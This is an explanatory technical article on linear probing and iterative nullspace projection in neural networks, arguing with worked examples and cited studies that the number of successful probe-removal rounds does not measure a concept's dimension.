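# Counting the directions of a concept: what it means when linear probes still succeed after repeated removal

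## Probes, directions and the different meanings of dimension

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on the internal state of a neural network to predict a property of the network's input, such as a word's part of speech or the direction a ball rolls in a video. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to about 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

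A probe that works yields a direction in the network's internal space, and a researcher can delete that direction and train a second probe on what remains. Often the second probe works too, and so does the tenth. Some researchers have taken the number of successful repeats as the number of dimensions that the concept occupies. Whether this is correct depends on the meaning of "dimension", which has at least four meanings for a concept inside a network, and these can give different numbers.

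### Activations, labels and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. After each layer it has an activation, a list of d numbers that can be treated as a vector h, or a point in a space with d axes. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, d is 1,024. Researchers studying transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, usually look at the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

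Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation in that stream singles out the coordinate axes, so rotating the whole space preserves the computation. A concept may therefore lie along any direction, meaning any fixed mixture of the coordinates. We can write a direction as a vector ŵ of length one. The dot product h·ŵ, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, gives the extent of an activation h along that direction. Several independent directions span a subspace, and their number is the subspace's dimension, or rank.

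To look for a concept, a researcher collects inputs, marks each with a concept label y (say, 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one), runs the model on them and stores the activations. A linear probe then has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W holds the weights and b the offsets. For a numerical label g does nothing; for classes it is usually the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the prediction error on the labelled examples and leaves the model itself alone.

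With a yes-or-no label, the probe's prediction depends on h only through a single weighted sum, so the probe defines one direction. With C classes, it defines up to C − 1 directions, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. A single probe for a six-way label can therefore define five directions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses C − 1 directions for its concept subspaces.

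A probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. For instance, a probe can memorise a label for each word. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, subtract its score from the first probe's, and count only the difference as decodability.

### Removing a direction

The standard way to delete a direction is orthogonal projection:

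h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

The formula subtracts the part of h that lies along ŵ and keeps the part at right angles to it. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the average activation is (2, 1) for class A and (1, 3) for class B, and a probe has learned the direction ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). The averages score 2 and 3 along ŵ, so a cut-off at 2.5 separates them. Projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the first average, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), and 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from the second, which leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Both now score zero along ŵ, so the probe can no longer separate them. But the averages are still two units apart, and a new probe along (0.8, −0.6) gives them scores of 1 and −1.

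Researchers therefore need to distinguish frozen probes from refitted ones. A frozen probe is trained before the removal and applied unchanged afterwards. It must fail once its own direction is removed, whatever the activations still contain. A refitted probe is trained from scratch on the projected activations, and its performance is the residual decodability of the concept.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the difference between frozen and refitted probes with a representation that stores a label twice, h = (y, y). If the first probe uses the first coordinate, projection leaves (0, y). The frozen probe then fails, but a refitted probe recovers y exactly from the second coordinate. The same can happen in trained networks. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, Jiang's probe had an accuracy of 1.000 before the removal, and the refitted probe had the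 same accuracy after it.

Only the refitted probe, then, can show whether a removal has worked, but refitting is not the better choice everywhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared truth probes across variants of a prompt, fitting them on trials with an "ally" and testing them on trials with a "rival". In the variant with the widest gap, the frozen and refitted probes both scored 1.000 on the ally trials, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. A refitted probe can differ from the earlier one because the activations changed or because training arrived at a different direction, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

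### From a run of probes to a dimension

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats both steps until a new probe fails. They wanted to remove information such as gender from word representations. In passing, they described the gender subspace of GloVe, a set of word embeddings from the 2010s, as spanned by "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

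Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, later ran the loop on video encoders, networks that turn a clip into activations, aiming to estimate how many dimensions motion direction has. It took about 20 orthogonal probes to exhaust the information that distinguishes physically possible clips from impossible ones. Motion direction took 40 to 50 probes about a third of the way through the network, and up to 80 near the output. Joseph and colleagues concluded that these models spread physical variables over high-dimensional subspaces rather than keeping the compact state variables of a physics engine. They also had evidence from steering the activations, which does not depend on the probe count.

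Every probe in the series is at right angles to all the earlier ones and beats chance. The inference is that each probe therefore detects a further part of the concept, and that the concept has as many dimensions as there were successful probes.

The step to "a further piece" is doubtful. Two probes with perpendicular weights can still carry the same information, because what they carry depends on how the activations vary. When h = (y, y), for example, the two coordinate directions are perpendicular but both carry y. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the video result in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They accept the removal and steering evidence as findings about the model's own coordinates, and dispute only the reading of the count as an intrinsic dimension.

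### Four quantities

The *erasure count* is the number of rounds the loop completes before a new probe fails the stopping rule. It depends on the procedure, including the type of probe, the amount of data and the threshold for failure. It can also differ from the removed rank, which is the number of independent dimensions removed. For example, a probe for motion direction predicts the sine and cosine of an angle, so each round can remove two dimensions.

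The *guarding rank* is the smallest number of dimensions that must be removed to hide the label by a given standard. The usual standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can use the activations to do better than a constant guess, one that gives the same answer every time. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this by accuracy, with the most common class as the constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used a stricter condition, that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess on any convex loss, a type of error measure that includes squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. They proved that this condition holds exactly when all classes have the same average activation.

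In the two-dimensional example, the averages still differed after the first removal, so the label was not guarded. If the researcher had instead projected out the mean difference, the vector (1, −2) from one average to the other, both averages would have ended up at (2, 1), and one removal would have been enough.

Linear guardedness hides a label only from linear probes. If the label depends on whether a coordinate is far from zero in either direction, the two classes can have the same average and every linear probe fails, but a probe that squares the coordinate can still recover the label. Under the strongest standard, the edited activations must be statistically independent of the label, so no probe of any kind could recover it. A guarding rank therefore means little unless the standard is specified.

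The *sufficient dimension* comes from statistics and is about keeping information, where the guarding rank is about destroying it. It is the smallest number of linear coordinates that preserve everything the activations say about the label. *Golden Ratio-Based Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024) gives the condition as

Y ⊥ X | βᵀX,

which reads: once the few weighted sums βᵀX are known, the full vector X adds nothing about Y. The idea has been in use since the early 1990s, and *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) credits it to the statisticians Li and Cook.

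Statisticians would like to define *the* smallest such subspace as the intersection of all subspaces that meet the condition, but *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) warns that this intersection may not meet the condition itself. Jiang's doubled label is an example. Either coordinate of (y, y) is enough alone, but the two axes share only the zero point, which carries no information about the label. The sufficient dimension is still one, but no single direction can be singled out as the concept's direction.

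The *used dimensions* are the directions that, when altered inside the running model, change its output in the way expected for the concept. Unlike the other three quantities, they cannot be computed from stored activations and labels, because they depend on what the later layers do with the activations.

### One hidden number in many coordinates

Jin and colleagues built a case in which most of these quantities are known exactly. A hidden number S is drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and the label is yes if S is positive or zero and no if it is negative. Any number of other random numbers, all unrelated to the label, can be added. An invertible mixing, which loses no information, blends S and these other numbers into the coordinates that an observer sees. Even if there are a thousand coordinates, each with a trace of S, the concept still comes from one number. For every such mixing,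 the sufficient dimension is one, and the guarding rank is also one, even by the strict standard of independence.

Two coordinates are enough to see the erasure count part company with them. Let N be the irrelevant number, with the same spread as S, and let the observer see

x = (S + N, N).

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers S, so a well-trained probe points along (1, −1) and classifies perfectly. Projecting out that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N and so still contains S, mixed with noise. A refitted probe gets about 65% of the labels right, where chance is 50%. Any stopping rule that accepts this score leads to a second removal, which leaves nothing, so the count is two. If the observer had seen (S, N) directly, the first probe would have pointed along (1, 0), removing that direction would have left only N, and the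 count would have been one.

The concept is the same in both cases. A single removal would also have been enough in the mixed case if it had deleted the direction (1, 0), the first coordinate, because that leaves only N, which is independent of the label. A probe instead finds (1, −1), the direction that reads the label best, because it is trained only to read the label. In general, the direction that reads best is not the one whose removal hides the most.

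The example does not determine the number of used dimensions. A later layer might subtract the coordinates and act on S, using one dimension, or it might respond only to N and use none. The activations, the labels and every probe score would be identical in both cases.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A concept is decodable when an outside classifier can recover it from the activations. Belinkov stresses that this classifier, or probe, is trained separately from the model, so a high score doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. For example, Barez and colleagues mention that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

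Recent interventions suggest that the gap is real and sometimes large. Kumar and Prasad (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the circles and helices that arithmetic concepts form in the activations of language models. Altering one of these shapes, in at most five dimensions, had about 61% of the effect on the output of altering everything the probe had picked out, in a median of nine dimensions.

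Inspecting a probe's weights also doesn't reveal which part of it the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into finer features and switched off equal-sized sets of them. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

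## The removal loop and the curve it produces

Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP to hide an attribute, such as gender or race, from any linear classifier later applied to the activations. They wanted to make decisions about hiring or loans fairer by preventing them from depending on such attributes. Earlier methods either deleted a few directions picked by hand or trained the network against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the attribute. INLP learns its directions from labelled data and needs only a linear probe and a projection.

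### One round at a time

The method takes its name from the nullspace of the probe's weight matrix W, which is the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. On these vectors the probe gives the same answer every time. Projecting the activations onto the nullspace therefore disables the probe, and if W has a single row, the operation is the direction removal described earlier. The loop then trains a new probe on what is left:

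```
input: activations X (one row per example), labels y, a stopping rule

directions = empty list
P = identity matrix
rounds = 0

repeat:
    train a new linear probe on X P
    score the probe on held-out activations, multiplied by the same P
    if the score meets the stopping rule: exit the loop
    add every row of the probe's weight matrix W to directions
    P = projection onto the space perpendicular to all directions
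    rounds = rounds + 1

return P, rounds, and the rank of directions
```

Here `rounds` is the erasure count and the rank of `directions` is the removed rank. In the original algorithm, the researcher chose the number of rounds beforehand, and the loop had no stopping test. Later users mostly stop when the score falls below a threshold.

An orthogonal projection moves each activation to the nearest point of the nullspace, so no other projection onto that space changes the data less. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that removing a direction changes the distance between two activations by at most the difference between their components along that direction, so two words with equal gender components stay exactly as far apart as before when the gender direction is removed.

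### Why the probes are perpendicular

For a linear probe with a convex loss, each training example changes the weights only along its own activation. If the weights start at zero and are trained by plain gradient descent, the final weight vector is a weighted sum of training activations. After the first removal, no activation has any component along ŵ₁, so no weighted sum of them has one either. The second probe must therefore be perpendicular to the first, and by the same argument, each later probe must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

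This makes the projections easy to combine. If we write the first two as P₁ = I − ŵ₁ŵ₁ᵀ and P₂ = I − ŵ₂ŵ₂ᵀ, their product is

P₂P₁ = I − ŵ₁ŵ₁ᵀ − ŵ₂ŵ₂ᵀ + ŵ₂(ŵ₂·ŵ₁)ŵ₁ᵀ.

The last term is zero because the directions are perpendicular. The remaining terms form the projection that removes the plane containing both directions. The two removals can be done in either order, and applying the product a second time changes nothing.

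A product of projections does not have these properties in general. Suppose the first round leaves activations of the form (0, y). Probes with weights (0, 1) and (1, 1) then make identical predictions, because the first coordinate is always zero. Removing (0, 1) sends every activation to zero, but removing (1, 1) turns (0, y) into (−y/2, y/2), so the data have as many dimensions as before and the next probe can still read y perfectly.

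Probes like (1, 1) can occur in practice. If the weights start from random values, their component along a deleted direction may remain after training, since activations with no component along that direction produce no gradient along it. Adam, a popular training algorithm, can also produce such probes because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. Ravfogel and colleagues guarded against the problem by storing all the directions and recomputing the projection from the full list in every round, as in the pseudocode.

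Jin and colleagues ran a version of the loop that only multiplies the projections together, with the Adam settings from the video study by Joseph and colleagues. The synthetic activations had four dimensions and each probe removed two directions, so two rounds that removed perpendicular directions would have removed all four dimensions. In one condition the loop averaged 5.75 rounds, even with a cap of eight. Counting two directions per round would give the concept 11.5 dimensions in a four-dimensional space.

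### Rounds and removed rank

With a yes-or-no label and perpendicular probes, each round removes one dimension, so the erasure count equals the removed rank. With more classes, the removed rank can exceed the erasure count because the loop deletes every row of W in each round. The part-of-speech probe that Wang and colleagues trained on Pythia-410M spans 15 directions. Ten rounds with such a probe could delete 150 of the model's 1,024 dimensions, compared with ten for a yes-or-no probe.

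Multiplying the number of rounds by the number of directions per probe gives only an upper limit on the removed rank, since the rows of a weight matrix may be linearly dependent. Computing the rank of all the stored directions together avoids this overcount. For the same reason, comparisons between concepts with different numbers of classes should use removed rank, not rounds, on the horizontal axis.

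### The shape of the curve

The loop produces a score after every round, and these scores form a curve of residual decodability against removed rank. The curve starts at the accuracy of an ordinary probe. It must reach chance once the removed rank equals the number of dimensions in the activations, because nothing is left for a probe to read. The erasure count depends only on where the curve crosses the stopping threshold, so curves with very different shapes can have the same count.

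In the gender experiment on GloVe, the accuracy of linear classification of male- and female-biased words fell from 100% to 54.4% in the first ten rounds, then to 49.3% by round 35. The first ten rounds account for about nine-tenths of the drop. The other 25 lowered accuracy by only about five points, so the total of 35 rounds mostly reflects the length of this slow decline.

Probe performance can also decline slowly. Jin and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a hand is touching an object, using activations from the video encoder V-JEPA2. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. On clips from around the moment of touch, the score was 0.924 after one removal and still 0.778 after ten. On photographs, with activations from a slightly later layer, it fell from 0.827 to 0.598. When the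 decline is this slow, a small change in the threshold can change the count by many rounds. The curves also rose in places, which can happen when probes are refitted on limited data, so a single crossing of the threshold isn't decisive.

On a plateau, the score stays level over several removals. The curve for Jiang's bracket-tracking transformer began with one, and the refitted probe scored as well after the first removal as before it. A plateau near the top means that the deleted directions were enough to read the label but not necessary for it. A lower plateau is a reason to check the procedure. The loop may be deleting directions that the data no longer occupy, as with the (1, 1) probe above. Or the researcher may have the wrong figure for chance. If 70% of the examples share one label, a constant guess scores 70%, and a sensible probe won't score far below that after any number of removals.

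The accuracy curve can fall below chance when a researcher fits and tests the projection on the same examples. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson (2024) applied INLP to whole collections of texts labelled positive or negative, then trained new probes on part of each collection and tested them on the rest. With word-count representations, accuracy fell almost immediately to zero, although chance was 50%. The same pattern appeared with BERT, a 2018 language model, after more rounds, especially with larger datasets.

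Johansson explains the effect with a simpler method that removes the mean difference, so that the two class averages coincide. Holding out one example then shifts the average of its class away from it, which leaves the example closer to the average of the other class. A classifier that picks the nearest average will therefore get it wrong. The projection makes the arrangement of the data depend on the labels, even when the original labels were random. Fitting the projection on separate examples avoids this problem. Without that precaution, the curve can make a concept look exhausted when it is not.

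### The original experiments

For the GloVe experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words and measured how far each lay along the direction from "she" to "he". The 7,500 words furthest towards each end became the male-biased and female-biased classes, and 7,500 words near the middle became a neutral class. They then ran 35 rounds of removal, each time training a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, to separate the three classes.

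"Null It Out" compares ten rounds of INLP with the removal of ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions, and the paper concludes that embeddings encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of. The comparison may have been uneven, because the paper counts ten rounds as ten directions. A three-class support vector machine can have three independent weight vectors, so ten rounds could have removed up to thirty dimensions.

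The labels are a better reason to be cautious about the count. Each word's class came from its position along a single direction, "he" minus "she". That coordinate determines the label, so the sufficient dimension is one by construction, yet probes kept succeeding for many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues said they expected the loop to remove the "he" minus "she" direction early and then find other directions that correlate with the same labelling. Their experiment shows that many directions in GloVe predict the label, but not that gender, as they defined it, has many dimensions.

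The method blocked linear classifiers, the only kind it was designed to block. As expected, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds. The embeddings also remained useful. On SimLex-999, a test of how well word similarities match human ratings, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489, an improvement the team could not explain.

The largest counts come from an experiment on 393,423 short biographies, in which a classifier had to predict a person's profession without relying on gender. The number of rounds depended on how the researchers represented the text:

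| Representation of the biography | Rounds | Profession accuracy before and after | Gender gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

The gender gap is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicts their profession, combined over 28 professions. INLP roughly halved this gap for FastText and BERT, but it also lowered accuracy by five to six points.

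Ravfogel and colleagues chose the number of rounds themselves, and called the choice "somehow arbitrary" when discussing a related experiment, so these numbers don't measure how many dimensions gender has. Each round also trained its probe on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because they wanted to hide gender within every profession as well as overall. One probe might separate male from female nurses and the next male from female professors, so the 300 BERT probes were not all trained on the same problem.

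The related experiment used a classifier that predicted the sentiment of tweets. The attribute to hide was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. Over the first 180 rounds, sentiment accuracy barely fell, while the gap between the two groups shrank considerably. After that, both fell faster. The team advised choosing the number of rounds according to how much accuracy one is willing to give up for fairness.

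### From a setting to a dimension

The remark that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions comes from a passage about the earlier methods, which removed one direction or a few. It explains why removing a few hand-picked directions is not enough. Out of context, though, it sounds like an estimate of the size of a gender subspace, and later work adopted that reading explicitly. Joseph and colleagues defined the "effective dimensionality" of a variable as the number of probes they could train before performance approached chance, and doubled that number for the variable "direction" because each of its probes had two outputs. Jin and colleagues note that other researchers have used the number of removed directions to decide how many random directions to delete as a control, which matches the size of the edit without assuming anything about the concept.

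INLP counts from recent language models are easy to read as the number of dimensions a concept occupies. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) gave models maths problems with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as using emoji or refusing to answer. They ran the loop until probes could no longer tell the two versions apart. At layer 20, this removed 18 to 23 dimensions for each of six personas in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Llama, refitted linear probes then scored 49% to 55% on held-out examples, close to chance (50%), while a nonlinear classifier still reached 73% to 79%.

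Malik and ElSherief treat these ranks as the sizes of persona subspaces, and suggest that Llama responds more gradually to their edits because it represents a persona in fewer dimensions. The ranks are weak evidence for this. Writing in capitals and refusing to answer both have a rank of 22 in Llama, but in Qwen they have ranks of 35 and 26. If rank measured how complex a persona is, we would expect the ranks to be more similar across the two models.

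The rank reported for a probe subspace doesn't always come from a removal loop. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues studied arithmetic in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They averaged the activations for each value of a concept, such as each of the ten possible last digits of an answer, and used a singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions along which these averages differ most. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept the leading directions whose spread exceeded the 99th percentile of the shuffled results. The resulting subspaces had a median rank of nine, a mean of 18.3 and a maximum of 199.

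This procedure can give a concept with V values a rank of at most V − 1, because V averages measured from their common centre can differ along at most V − 1 directions. The median rank of nine equals the limit for a digit, which has ten values. The maximum of 199 equals the limit for a concept with 200 values, and the study included concepts of that size, such as the two tens digits in an addition combined with the carry (10 × 10 × 2). Much of the variation in rank may therefore come from how finely the researchers divided each concept.

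Deleting such a subspace makes the averages for the different values nearly equal, and Belrose and colleagues proved that equal averages are the condition for linear guardedness. The arithmetic ranks are thus closer to guarding ranks than to erasure counts. A nine from this study and a 22 from the persona study are therefore different quantities, even though both describe a Llama model with about eight billion parameters.

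## Why a new probe succeeds after the old direction is gone

The direction that best predicts a label is usually different from the direction a researcher must remove to hide the label. INLP removes the predictive direction, so some of the difference between the classes remains, and the next probe can use it. Under a few simplifying assumptions, both directions have short formulas, and these also give the number of rounds INLP takes.

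### Two directions for one label

Suppose a yes-or-no label splits the activations into two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The class averages differ by the vector δ, the mean difference. Both classes have the same scatter around their averages, described by a covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal gives the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how strongly pairs of coordinates vary together. The scatter may carry other information, but it is noise for a probe trained on this label.

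The best direction for a probe is then

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Statisticians call it the Fisher discriminant. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that it maximises the ratio of the score's between-class variance to its within-class variance, and that no other score has a higher AUROC in this Gaussian setting. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from noisy directions and lets it cancel noise that several coordinates share.

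To hide the label by removing a single direction, we have to remove the mean difference δ. A projection P changes this difference to Pδ, which is zero only if the removed subspace contains δ. Because the two classes have the same scatter, removing δ makes their distributions identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. The guarding rank is therefore one even by the strictest standard. The sufficient dimension is also one, because the single score w·h preserves all the information the activations contain about the label.

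The directions w and δ coincide only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Otherwise, removing w leaves part of δ behind. The research group EleutherAI proved that, with a yes-or-no label and the usual convex losses, a linear predictor can beat a constant guess only if its weights have a positive dot product with δ. Conversely, any direction with a positive dot product can beat a constant guess after suitable scaling and shifting. Given enough data, a refitted probe can therefore exploit whatever is left of the mean difference, however small.

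### A worked example

Suppose two classes have averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it cannot separate them on its own. But it shares noise with the first coordinate, so a probe can use it to estimate that noise and subtract it.

Here Σ⁻¹δ points along (1, −0.8), so the probe computes h₁ − 0.8h₂. This score has the same class averages as h₁ alone, 1 and −1, but its standard deviation within each class is 0.6 instead of 1. The probe therefore gets about 95.2% of labels right, compared with 84.1% using only h₁.

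Projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves the perpendicular direction (0.8, 1), so a new probe computes 0.8h₁ + h₂. The class averages of this score are 0.8 and −0.8, and its standard deviation is about 1.71, which gives the refitted probe an accuracy of about 68.0%. The first probe's direction was about 39 degrees away from the mean difference δ, so removing it left 62% of δ's length. If we project out (1, 0) instead, only the second coordinate remains, and accuracy falls to 50%.

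The size of the effect depends on the noise correlation. At zero correlation, the two directions coincide, and one removal lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 50%. At 0.5, the first probe scores 87.6% and the refitted probe 64.7%. At 0.99, the first probe is almost perfect, and the refitted one still scores 69.1%. The class averages are the same throughout, so these differences come entirely from the noise.

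Regularization, a penalty on large weights, moves a probe towards the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* treats the two directions as opposite ends of one family, with the strength of regularization determining where a probe falls between them. In the worked example, adding 9 to each diagonal entry of Σ gives a probe along (10, −0.8), close to δ. A less accurate probe like this one can be a better choice for removal. Its accuracy is only 85.7%, but after its direction is removed, a new unregularized probe scores just 53.0%.

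The mismatch also occurs without Gaussian data. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for least-squares regression. If X contains the activations and y the labels, both centered on zero, the best single direction to remove is Xᵀy, which for a yes-or-no label points along δ, but INLP first removes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The paper concludes that INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. If the probe instead maximises its covariance with the label rather than its predictive accuracy, the two directions agree and the loop removes only as many dimensions as it must.

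In the same paper's experiment on biographies, one INLP removal barely affected the gender information in BERT's activations. A classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.3% to 99.0%.

### Weights and patterns in other fields

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. An electrode can have a large weight even if its signal differs little between conditions. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* therefore multiplies the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the data before mapping them. In the two-class model, the weights are Σ⁻¹δ, so multiplying by Σ recovers the mean difference δ.

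There is some direct evidence that brain classifiers use shared noise. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* reports that classifiers gave higher weights to voxels (small volumes in a brain scan) whose noise correlated more strongly with that of other voxels. The relationship was consistent across participants but weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.045, so it explains little about any single weight.

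A similar correction exists for concept activation vectors, which are directions used to represent human concepts inside a network. In a two-dimensional simulation, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) placed the concept along one axis and added a distractor, which was random variation along a direction that could be rotated. The classifier's weights turned away from the concept axis, which reduced the distractor's effect. A vector fitted to the pattern of the activations rather than to the classification task recovered the axis exactly.

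### How many rounds the loop takes

Jin and colleagues proved that a second probe succeeds in their two-coordinate example because the first fitted direction is not parallel to the covariance between activations and label. They also showed that this holds for every finite strength of the ridge penalty, a common form of regularization. The same reasoning gives an exact count for the two-class model with any number of coordinates.

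Suppose the loop has removed a subspace V. The next probe w must be perpendicular to V. Among such directions, the best one makes Σw match δ, up to scale, everywhere outside V. Inside V the two can differ freely, so

Σw = cδ − v,

where c is a number and v is some vector in V. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ gives

w = cΣ⁻¹δ − Σ⁻¹v.

The first probe is Σ⁻¹δ. In the second round v is a multiple of that vector, so the second probe is a mixture of Σ⁻¹δ and Σ⁻²δ. The third also contains Σ⁻³δ, and so on. After k rounds, the removed subspace is

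span{Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ}.

The loop ends when this subspace contains δ, because the class averages then coincide.

To find when that happens, we split δ into components along the eigenvectors of Σ. Each eigenvalue is the noise variance along its eigenvector, and eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues together span an eigenspace. Let m be the number of distinct eigenvalues on whose eigenspaces δ has a component. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each component by its eigenvalue, which rescales the components but adds no new ones. All the vectors in the sequence therefore stay within one m-dimensional space.

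Because the m eigenvalues differ, any m consecutive vectors in the sequence δ, Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, … are linearly independent. So δ is not a combination of the removed directions until round m, when those directions span the whole m-dimensional space, which includes δ. Erasure therefore takes exactly m rounds, where m is the number of distinct noise variances among the directions in which the mean difference has a nonzero component.

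The linear algebra behind this is standard. *On bounds for rank growth of iterands in conjugate gradients* (Lungová and Plešinger, 2026) uses the same rule for sequences of the form b, Ab, A²b, and so on, where A is a matrix and b a vector. In its example, A has 100 distinct eigenvalues, but b has components along only 50 of the eigenvectors, so the sequence spans 50 dimensions.

In the worked example, the noise variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). The mean difference has a component along both, so the count is two. With zero correlation, the noise covariance has only one distinct eigenvalue, so the count is one.

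Three coordinates with independent noise show the pattern more clearly. Let the class averages be (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), and change only the noise variances:

| Noise variances | Distinct values | First probe | After one removal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 95.8% | 50% | – | – |
| 1, 1, 16 | 2 | 92.5% | 59.3% | 50% | – |
| 1, 4, 16 | 3 | 87.4% | 67.0% | 56.9% | 50% |

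The mean difference is identical in all three rows, and removing it would reduce accuracy to 50% in one step. But the loop takes one, two or three rounds, depending on how many different variances the noise has.

Statisticians have a closely related result for partial least squares, a regression method that builds its prediction from one direction at a time. *On optimal linear prediction* (2024) credits Helland with a 1990 proof that, under a suitable model, the version of the algorithm without sampling error stops by itself after m steps. In *On the diversity and similarity of mathematical models in science* (2022), m is the number of eigenvectors of the covariance matrix needed to express the regression coefficients. Partial least squares starts from the covariance with the label and multiplies by Σ, while INLP starts from Σ⁻¹δ and multiplies by Σ⁻¹. In the two-class model, both sequences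 eventually span the same m-dimensional space. The regression predicts only one quantity, so m does not count the quantities being predicted.

In real activations, measured noise variances are almost never exactly equal, and a mean difference almost always has at least a tiny component along every eigenvector, so the rule's exact count is usually the full width of the activations. In Pythia-410M, the count would be 1,024 for nearly any yes-or-no concept that fits the model, so it couldn't distinguish a simple concept from a complicated one.

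In practice, loops stop earlier, when the scores fall below a threshold. The count therefore depends on how quickly the refitted probes get worse, which is still affected by the noise variances and how δ is spread among them. This could also explain why Joseph and colleagues found, in their video result, that the count for motion direction rose towards the output. Later layers may represent motion in more dimensions, but a change in the surrounding variation could also lengthen the loop, and the count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

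### Support vector machines and boundary points

The formula Σ⁻¹δ gives the direction of least-squares probes and, with enough data, of logistic regression on Gaussian classes with equal scatter. Much of the original INLP work used support vector machines, which find their direction differently. When a line or plane can separate the classes perfectly, a support vector machine uses the one with the widest gap on either side, which depends only on the points at the edge of each class.

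Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argue that the direction found by a support vector machine is a poor choice for removal. They draw two datasets whose classes have the same outer boundaries but different arrangements of points inside. The support vector machine finds the same direction in both. Removing it mixes the classes well when the interior points are evenly spread, but leaves them fairly easy to separate when the points are bunched.

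Suppose, for example, that the positive class has 100 points. Four are the corners of a rectangle, at (1, 3), (1, −3), (5, 3) and (5, −3), and the other 96 are all at (3, 2). The negative class has four corners at (−1, 3), (−1, −3), (−5, 3) and (−5, −3), and 96 points at (−3, −2). The widest gap between the classes is between the facing vertical edges of the two rectangles, so the support vector machine's direction is (1, 0), and it classifies every point correctly.

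Removing that direction leaves only the second coordinate. That coordinate is positive for 98 of the 100 positive points and negative for 98 of the negative points, so a new probe can score 98%. If the 96 interior points had been at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) instead, the support vector machine would have found the same first direction, because interior points don't affect it. But the new probe would have scored 50%.

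Classes in real data often overlap, and a support vector machine must then trade the width of the gap against the number of errors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that if errors are few, many interior points still have no influence. They also cite an earlier proof that, when the classes are perfectly separable, removing the support vector machine's widest-gap direction leaves no perfect linear classifier. But this guarantees only that any new linear classifier makes at least one mistake, so its accuracy could still be far above chance.

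In the two-class version of the GloVe gender experiment, INLP needed 14 rounds to bring accuracy down to 50.5%, while Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached 50.6% by removing the mean difference once.

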